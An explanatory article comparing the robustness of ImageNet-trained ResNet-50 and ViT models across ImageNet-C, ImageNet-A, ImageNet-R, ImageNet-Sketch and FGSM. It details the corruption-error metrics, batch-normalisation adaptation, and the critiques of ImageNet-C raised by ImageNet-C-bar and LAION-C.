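# Robustness of ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and ViT models on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and FGSM inputs

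## ImageNet, ResNet-50, ViT and the five tests

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is how well it maintains its accuracy when the test images differ from its training images, whether through fog, an odd camera angle, a change from photograph to drawing, or a deliberate alteration of the pixels. A systematic difference of this kind is called a distribution shift. Most research on robustness uses models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Studies often compare ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, with the Vision Transformer (ViT), from 2020. They often use five tests: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and an attack called FGSM.

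### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of images labelled with concepts from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The full collection is called ImageNet-21K. Most models are trained on a subset, ImageNet-1K, which comes from an annual competition and has had the same class list since 2012. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. No class is a subcategory of another, but some distinctions are very fine, with 120 classes for breeds of dog.

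The organisers collected candidate images by searching for class names in several languages on image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then confirmed that each image contained the named object. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-1 accuracy on the unmodified validation images is called clean accuracy. It is slightly harsh because each image has only one label, even if the photograph shows several nameable things. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) lists ResNet-50 at 76.2% on the original labels and 82.5% on a cleaned-up set, so some of the measured error comes from the labels rather than the model.

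### How ResNet-50 classifies an image

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks that includes ResNet-50. The basic operation of ResNet-50 is the convolution, in which a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it at each position. The output is a map of how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position.

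ResNet-50 takes a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels. The first layer is a convolution with 64 filters, each 7 by 7, that moves two pixels at a time, which halves the grid to 112 by 112. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and halves the grid again, to 56 by 56. Sixteen blocks follow, in stages of three, four, six and three. Between stages the grid shrinks to 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and then 7 by 7, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. Each block contains three convolutions: a 1 by 1 that reduces the number of channels, a 3 by 3 that combines neighbouring positions, and another 1 by 1 that restores the channels. After the last block, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over the grid, and a final layer turns those averages into 1,000 class scores. The name refers to 50 layers: the first convolution, the 48 convolutions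 in the blocks and the final layer.

What set these networks apart was the shortcut around each block. If $x$ is the block's input and $F$ the function that its convolutions compute, the block outputs

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

Kaiming He and colleagues found that plain networks got worse as they got deeper, even on the training images. On the validation set, their plain 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. With shortcuts, the deeper network did better, at 25.03% against 27.88%. They argue that when a block only needs to pass its input on, pushing $F$ towards zero is easier than learning to copy the input through several nonlinear layers.

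Batch normalisation comes after every convolution. During training it subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it usually uses fixed averages stored from training. This affects robustness because a foggy test image is then normalised with averages from clear images.

### How ViT-B/16 classifies an image

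In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the Transformer, originally built for machine translation, to images with as few changes as they could. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the "Base" size and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

The model cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of non-overlapping patches, 196 in all. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one learned matrix $E$, the same for every patch, maps them to a vector of length 768. To these 196 vectors the model adds one more, the class token, which starts from a learned value and ends up carrying the information for the final decision. It also adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because the layers that follow would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered bag. The starting sequence is therefore

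$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_p^1E;\; \dots;\; x_p^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}.$$

Twelve identical layers then update all 197 vectors:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention. In each of its 12 heads, every vector yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares each query with all the keys, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and replaces each vector by the weighted sum of the values:

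$$\text{SA}(z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)v,$$

where $D_h = 64$ is the length of a query. The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each vector separately. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by the mean and variance of its own entries and, unlike batch normalisation, stores no averages from the training images. Both updates add their input back in, as ResNet's shortcuts do. After the twelfth layer a linear classifier reads the class token and produces the 1,000 scores.

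ResNet-50 and ViT differ most in how much of the image a single layer can combine. A 3 by 3 convolution mixes only adjacent positions, so ResNet-50 combines information over larger areas gradually, layer by layer. Self-attention connects any patch to any other from the first layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that attend to most of the image. But ViT has to learn spatial relations that are built into convolution, which takes more data or heavier augmentation.

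ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters, according to Touvron and colleagues. ViT-S has 22 million, ViT-B 86 million and ViT-L 307 million. ViT-S is the natural model to compare with ResNet-50 because it is closest in size, while ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

### One name, many checkpoints

"ResNet-50" and "ViT-B/16" name architectures, but researchers test checkpoints, which are specific sets of trained weights. Checkpoints with the same name can be very different models.

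ViT-B/16's clean accuracy depends on its training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got 77.91% by training it on ImageNet-1K alone, and 83.97% by pretraining it on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K. Both figures are for images enlarged to 384 pixels on a side. A third kind of checkpoint is pretrained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images.

Touvron and colleagues showed that a different training recipe could also close that gap, without extra images. Their DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 and trains only on ImageNet-1K, yet it reaches 83.1% at 384 pixels and 81.8% at 224. During training, DeiT distorts images at random, erases rectangles, blends pairs of images together (Mixup) and pastes pieces of one into another (CutMix). It also uses weaker weight decay than the original ViT and drops whole layers at random. Transformers are sensitive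 to such training choices. When Touvron and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent and kept the other settings, DeiT-B fell from 81.8% to 74.5%, though they caution that those settings may not have suited the new optimiser.

Some DeiT models are trained with distillation, meaning that they also learn from the predictions of a convolutional "teacher" network. Plain DeiT-B's predictions differed from the teacher's on 13.3% of images, and the distilled DeiT-B's differed on 10.2%. A distilled DeiT is therefore a poor choice for isolating the transformer architecture's contribution.

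The name ResNet-50 also covers several different models. The familiar 76% checkpoint was trained with a light recipe close to the one used in 2015, with random crops, flips and colour changes. Touvron and colleagues also list a ResNet-50 trained with a different method, Grafit, that reaches 79.6%, almost level with DeiT-S at 79.8%. The ResNets in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' comparison replace batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image.

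The choice of checkpoint can change which model appears more robust. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found ViTs less robust to corruption than ResNets of similar size when trained only on ImageNet-1K, but more robust to most corruptions when pretrained on JFT-300M. Papers also report slightly different model and dataset sizes, depending on what they count. Bhojanapalli and colleagues count 23 million parameters in their ResNet-50, about two million fewer than the usual figure, and the difference is roughly the size of the final 1,000-class layer. They put ImageNet-21K at about 12.8 million images, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues report 14 million.

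### The five tests

All five tests measure a trained model on images that differ in some way from ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C. The sizes below for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch come from *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on adapting ViTs to images unlike their training data.

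| Test | Source of images | Images and classes | What is changed | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation set | 50,000 images in 75 versions each; 1,000 classes | Computer-generated noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions: 15 types at 5 severities | mCE (error relative to AlexNet, an older network; lower is better), or mean accuracy |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs | 7,500 images; 200 classes | No pixels; the builders kept photographs that a trained ResNet-50 gets wrong | Top-1 accuracy |
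| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and embroidery | 30,000 images; 200 classes | The medium, and with it textures and local image statistics | Top-1 accuracy |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | About 50,000 images; 1,000 classes | Sketches replace photographs | Top-1 accuracy |
| FGSM | ImageNet validation set, often a sample of it | Up to 50,000 images; 1,000 classes | Every pixel value shifts by a small fixed amount, in a direction computed from the model's own gradient | Top-1 accuracy at a stated epsilon |

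The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the only one of the five tests without a fixed set of images. It is a procedure that alters images separately for each model, changing each pixel value by at most epsilon. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, for instance, ran it on 1,000 validation images with an epsilon of one grey level out of 255. Using a different sample or epsilon in effect makes it a different test.

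### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich draw the line between corruption tests and adversarial tests with two formulas. Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x,y)$ an image and its label from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $C$ a set of corruptions. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

The inner term is the model's accuracy under one corruption $c$, and the expectation averages this accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. The corruptions, such as fog and noise, are generated without using the model.

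ImageNet-C approximates those frequencies by weighting its 15 corruption types equally, a convention that isn't based on measurements of how often snow or frosted glass affects real photos. An average can also hide a severe weakness. The ViT-Base checkpoint that Murphy and colleagues tested had a mean accuracy of 55.6% on ImageNet-C before any adaptation, but 77.9% under brightness changes and 32.6% under contrast changes.

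For adversarial robustness the expectation gives way to a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the pixels, and $b$ is a budget that keeps it small. In FGSM the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the budget is epsilon. With the minimum outside the probability, the formula describes a single $\delta$ that does the most damage across the whole dataset. Adversarial tests such as FGSM choose a fresh $\delta$ for every image, and the quantity they aim at has the minimum inside:

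$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le b} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

For the same budget, the second quantity can never be higher than the first, and it can be much lower. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and each of two permitted changes fools it on a different image. Applying either change to both images leaves accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who picks the change for each image separately brings it to zero.

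FGSM only approximates the worst-case accuracy within a given perturbation budget. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, too many to search every combination of small changes, so FGSM takes a single step in a direction expected to increase the model's loss. Accuracy on FGSM inputs is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within the same budget, usually finds more errors, so high accuracy under FGSM may be due to the weak search as much as to the model's robustness.

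ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are average-case tests because they measure accuracy on a different distribution, using images that no one adjusts to the model under test. ImageNet-A fits this category less clearly because its score is an average over a fixed set, but a ResNet-50's mistakes determined which photographs were included. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore advise caution about ViT's lead over ResNets on ImageNet-A, since its images may be harder for ResNets by design.

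## ImageNet-C: computer-generated image corruptions

ImageNet-C measures how much accuracy a classifier keeps on noisy, blurred, foggy or otherwise degraded photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it in 2019. It contains 75 corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation set, a total of 3.75 million images, all with their original labels.

### The 15 corruptions

Three of the corruptions add noise. Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a low-light photograph, shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles at the sensor, and impulse noise imitates the scattered wrong-coloured pixels that bit errors can cause. Four others blur the image. Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, glass blur a frosted window, motion blur a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur a camera moving quickly towards the object. The weather corruptions are snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog and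 brightness. The digital corruptions are contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which stretches or shrinks small regions of the image.

Some corruptions are barely visible at severity 1, while severity 5 can destroy most of an image's detail. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied a corruption from image to image, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. Researchers who generate the corruptions themselves and skip this step can get different scores.

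The test is informative only if the corruptions are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. They allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring. They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning a method, one for each group: speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels; Gaussian blur; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens; and changes in colour saturation. This rule leaves some cases unclear because a permitted distortion can closely resemble a test corruption, as speckle noise resembles all three of the test noises.

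### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs:

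$$\text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c^f.$$

Papers give both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 on everything and lower is better.

For example, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50's error under motion blur, averaged over the five severities, is 61%. AlexNet's is 78.6%. The ratio is 61 / 78.6 = 0.776, which gives ResNet-50 a CE of 78.

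Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the images wrong under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE would be the mean error. But the baseline affects the weighting, and using AlexNet gives somewhat more weight to errors on corruptions where AlexNet's error is low. One percentage point less error lowers the CE by about 1.8 points for brightness changes but only 1.1 for impulse noise.

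The table shows the 2019 results for a ResNet-50 trained only on clean ImageNet images. Its last column gives the relative CE, a variant of CE explained below.

| Group | Corruption | AlexNet's mean error (%) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
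| Blur | Glass | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

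This ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%. Its CEs range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur, and Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7. (The rounded entries in the table average 76.9.) *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet-C, so the model gets 60.8% of the corrupted images wrong on average, not 76.7%. Some papers report mCE, others report mean accuracy, and a few give results for severity 5 alone, so readers need to know which measure an ImageNet-C score uses before comparing it with another.

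Averaging over 15 corruption types prevents a method from scoring well by repairing only one of them. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising program on every image before ResNet-50 classified it, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the program also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise, and that this harm outweighed the benefit of removing noise. Similarly, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, a 2020 paper, cites earlier findings that training with Gaussian noise makes a model more robust to that noise but less robust to fog and contrast changes.

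### Relative mCE

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate to begin with. To measure the loss caused by corruption separately, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative corruption error, which they printed as

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The formula does not make clear whether to subtract the clean error once, from the total, or at each of the five severities. The published numbers only fit subtraction at each severity:

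$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^5 \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

The JPEG compression results show that relative corruption error (relative CE) subtracts the clean error at each of the five severity levels. ResNet-50's CE of 77% and AlexNet's mean error of 60.7% imply a mean error of about 46.7% for ResNet-50. Subtracting the clean errors (23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet) leaves 22.8 and 17.2 points, a ratio of about 133%, which is close to the published relative CE of 132%. Subtracting the clean error only once from each model's summed error would give about 81%.

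ResNet-50's relative mCE, the average over the 15 corruptions, is 105.0. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on ImageNet-C, a loss of roughly 35 points, while ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to 39.2%, a loss of about 37. ResNet-50 is therefore far more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it loses slightly more accuracy relative to clean images.

Relative mCE becomes unstable for corruptions that barely affect AlexNet, because the denominator is then small. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet, a compact network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images, has a relative CE of 229 on that corruption.

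Relative mCE also makes poor classifiers look better, because they have less accuracy to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on adversarially altered images. It had a clean error of 46.2% and an mCE of 94.0. Its relative mCE, calculated from their figures, is roughly 76, much better than the standard ResNet-50's 105.0. Yet it classifies only about 26% of the corrupted images correctly, against 39% for the standard model. Relative mCE is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

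### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the two measures to test whether seven years of architectural improvements had made classifiers more robust or only more accurate. The rows below come from their 2019 results.

| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
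| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE did not improve. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress on corrupted images came from higher accuracy in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

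That conclusion holds for the line from AlexNet through VGG to ResNet, but the bottom three rows of the table don't fit it. DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output on to many later layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE. ResNeXt-50, a ResNet variant with parallel paths in each block, is one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images and 8.5 points better in mCE. Larger versions of both designs did better still. So architecture could change corruption robustness by more than clean accuracy would suggest, even among convolutional networks trained on the same images. ResNet-50 was already a fairly weak representative of convolutional networks on this test in 2019, so a ViT that beats it on ImageNet-C isn't necessarily more robust than convolutional networks in general.

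### Why batch normalisation hurts ResNet-50 on corrupted images

Part of ResNet-50's loss on ImageNet-C comes from its batch normalisation layers, which at test time rely on averages stored from training. Suppose a channel had mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ over the training images. For an activation $z$ the layer first computes

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

On images like the training images, $\hat z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a corruption moves the channel's mean to $\mu_t$ and its standard deviation to $\sigma_t$, then $\hat z$ has mean $(\mu_t-\mu_s)/\sigma_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t/\sigma_s$. The next layer was trained on correctly normalised inputs, so this shift introduces an error that carries through the rest of the network. Fog, for example, lowers contrast, so edge-detecting filters in the first layer respond more weakly and $\sigma_t$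 is smaller than $\sigma_s$.

Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored batch normalization statistics with statistics computed on the corrupted images. The procedure uses no labels and does not change the convolution weights. For the standard ResNet-50, they computed the statistics over all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. This lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised mean accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Mean error fell in all four groups, from 73.3% to 58.4% for noise, from 64.9% to 55.7% for blur, from 53.9% to 43.8% for weather and from 54.4% to 41.5% for digital corruptions. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, written at about the same time, also reports that updating these statistics makes models significantly more robust without retraining.

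Few real systems will have 50,000 images with identical damage to hand, so Schneider and colleagues also tried small batches. With only $n$ test images the new statistics are unreliable, so they took a weighted average of new and old. The new statistics get the weight $w = n/(n+N)$ and the stored ones get the rest:

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

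The stored statistics count as much as $N$ test images. With eight test images and $N = 32$, the stored statistics keep 80% of the weight and the mCE is 65.0, which is most of the full improvement. Even a single test image helps with $N = 16$, giving an mCE of 71.4. But with $N = 1$, a single image gives an mCE of 117.8, worse than AlexNet, because half the weight then goes to statistics from that one image.

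Further evidence that shifted statistics matter comes from the size of the shift. For each corruption Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between old and new statistics, which for one channel is

$$\widetilde W^2 = \frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2.$$

Within each group of corruptions, ResNet-50's error rose almost linearly with this distance. A line fitted on the extra development corruption in each group predicted the error on the test corruptions to within about 6 points on average for noise and 11 for weather. These predictions are too rough to replace testing, but they are fairly informative given that they use no labels from the test corruptions.

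Removing batch normalisation improves robustness only slightly. Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which stores no averages, and another with Fixup initialisation and no normalisation layers. The models' mCEs were 72.4 and 72.0, a little better than the standard model's and about ten points worse than the adapted model's. Schneider and colleagues infer that models without batch normalisation suffer a similar internal shift, but that it is in the weights, where it is harder to correct.

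Adaptation also needs the corruption to be consistent. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error hardly changed (61.1% before, 60.9% after), because statistics averaged over fog, noise and blur don't match any one of them. The method would suit photographs taken through a dirty lens or during a long sandstorm, but not a stream of photographs from different people's phones. Test batches also need a mix of classes. ImageNet files are often stored in folders by class, and if a batch contains only goldfish, its statistics will partly reflect features of goldfish. On the other datasets, the benefit depended on the kind of shift. Error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.8% to 59.9%, while error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%.

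Adaptation helps little when models are trained on much more data. It improved the mCE of a large ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone from 66.6 to 56.7. With the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, mCE only went from 51.7 to 51.6, and an even larger pretrained model got slightly worse. One plausible reason is that the Instagram images included noise, blur and odd lighting, so the stored statistics already covered them.

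Given these results, a fair comparison of ResNet-50 and ViT on ImageNet-C gives both models the same access to test images. ResNet-50's usual score of 76.7 is partly due to outdated normalisation averages, which eight unlabelled images can largely correct. ViT's layer normalisation stores no averages, so it doesn't have this problem. ResNet-50's adapted score of 62.2 depends on processing many test images together, so comparing it with a ViT that processes them one at a time would favour ResNet-50. ViTs can also adapt to test images, but by other means, such as Murphy and colleagues' *NEO*.

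### Synthetic blur against real blur

Software generates all the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so its motion blur may differ from the blur a moving camera produces. Taori and colleagues argued in 2020 that robustness to synthetic corruptions is largely independent of robustness in the real world. To check this for blur, Hendrycks and colleagues collected Real Blurry Images. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They tested several versions of ResNet-50 on these photographs and on the four ImageNet-C blurs.

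Two of the versions used the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix combines random chains of simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colour levels. DeepAugment passes training images through an image-to-image network, such as one for compression, with random changes to the network's weights and activations.

| ResNet-50 version | Mean error on ImageNet-C blurs (%) | Error on Real Blurry Images (%) |
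|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 |
| Trained with speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Trained with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| Trained with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| Trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Trained on adversarially altered images | 74 | 71.6 |

Every change that lowered the error on synthetic blur also lowered it on real blur, and the adversarially trained model was worst on both. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as strong support for synthetic benchmarks. The result supports using them to find out which methods help, at least for blur.

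DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur. AugMix alone cut it by 11 points on the synthetic images and about 4 on the real ones. A big improvement on ImageNet-C is therefore likely to mean a real but much smaller improvement on actual photographs. The real-blur dataset has only 1,000 images, so the standard error of each score is around 1.6 percentage points. That is too large to rank AugMix, DeepAugment and ImageNet-21K pretraining, whose errors on real blur lie within 0.6 points of each other. The comparison also covers only blur, one of the four corruption groups, so it gives no direct evidence on whether performance under simulated snow or sensor noise predicts performance under real snow or noise.

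### Augmentation that resembles the test

Researchers may also have tuned their augmentation methods, knowingly or not, to the 15 corruptions. If so, mCE would fall because the training images had become more like the test images, and the model might be no better at handling a new kind of corruption.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 with speckle noise lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 68.3. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from the three noise corruptions, whose CEs dropped by 28 to 35 points each, while the CEs for zoom blur, fog and brightness did not change. Speckle noise isn't among the 15 test corruptions, so a literal reading of the rules allows this training, but it mostly teaches the model to handle noise rather than corruptions in general. This may be because corruptions from the same group mostly shift the network's internal statistics in similar ways,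 as Schneider and colleagues found.

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave a broader improvement, lowering error on all 15 corruptions and bringing mCE to 53.6. The noise group accounted for about a third of the total gain. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that neither method uses the ImageNet-C corruptions. The training images therefore don't copy the test corruptions directly, though DeepAugment's perturbed image-to-image networks could still produce pictures that look blurred or noisy.

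*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) introduced a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), that can test for this. It has ten new corruptions: blue noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, plasma noise, a checkerboard pattern, concentric sine waves, a single-frequency pattern, sparkles, inverse sparkles and the rippling distortion seen through water. A method that improves robustness in general should lower errors on both sets. If its gains shrink on ImageNet-C-bar, they probably depended on a resemblance to the original 15 corruptions.

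In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) summarize Mintun and colleagues as finding that augmentations proposed for robustness worked well only because they resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. The speckle noise result is consistent with this, but "only" seems too strong, because DeepAugment and AugMix still gained 7 points on the unaltered photographs in Real Blurry Images. A more cautious reading is that resemblance explains a large and varying part of the gains on ImageNet-C. A new training recipe therefore needs testing on corruptions that its designers did not have in mind, and this applies to ViT recipes with heavy augmentation as much as to ResNet-50.

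Another shortcoming of ImageNet-C is that most of its corruptions ignore distance from the camera. In real photographs, fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, and lens blur varies with an object's distance. ImageNet-3DCC imitates such effects using an estimate of the depth at each pixel.

### Are the corruptions still new to web-trained models?

ImageNet-C was created when most vision models were trained only on ImageNet. Many current models are trained on huge collections of web images, many of which are blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C can't show whether these models generalise, because their training data probably contained the same kinds of corruption.

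They support this with three observations about LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. When they searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, they easily found similar pictures. Models trained on web data also do well on the test, and their average accuracy stays near or above 60% even as the corruptions get stronger. Finally, ImageNet-C is closer to LAION than their own new test set is, with a Fréchet inception distance of about 40 compared with about 70. This distance compares the statistics of two image sets using a neural network's representations of the images.

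The new test set, LAION-C, has six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other small pictures. The other five break it into bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways with colour errors, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with patches from other photographs, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion comes in five strengths. Li and colleagues applied them to 4,368 ImageNet validation images and grouped the classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the test too. With 16 categories, random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

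A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with a modern recipe scored 19.9%, while a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1%, about the same as the average of 19 human participants (47.0%). The best participant scored 55.2%, and the best model, a very large transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. These ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 checkpoints differ in pretraining and size as well as architecture, so any of these could contribute to the gap between them. EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network also trained only on ImageNet-1K, scored 33.2%, so convolution alone does not explain ResNet-50's low score.

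Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large ViT on ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions added, to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify. Accuracy on the vertical lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, while accuracy on undistorted images stayed above 99%. The experiment also shows how much training on the test distortions can inflate a score, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule for ImageNet-C is meant to prevent. Training a model on billions of web images may break that rule unintentionally.

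The case against ImageNet-C is good but incomplete. Li and colleagues treat difficulty as a sign of novelty, but they made LAION-C hard by design, setting the strongest level of each distortion so that people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance. Their search for similar images shows that LAION contains blurred and noisy pictures, but it does not establish how much of a model's accuracy on ImageNet-C comes from having seen them. ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both tests.

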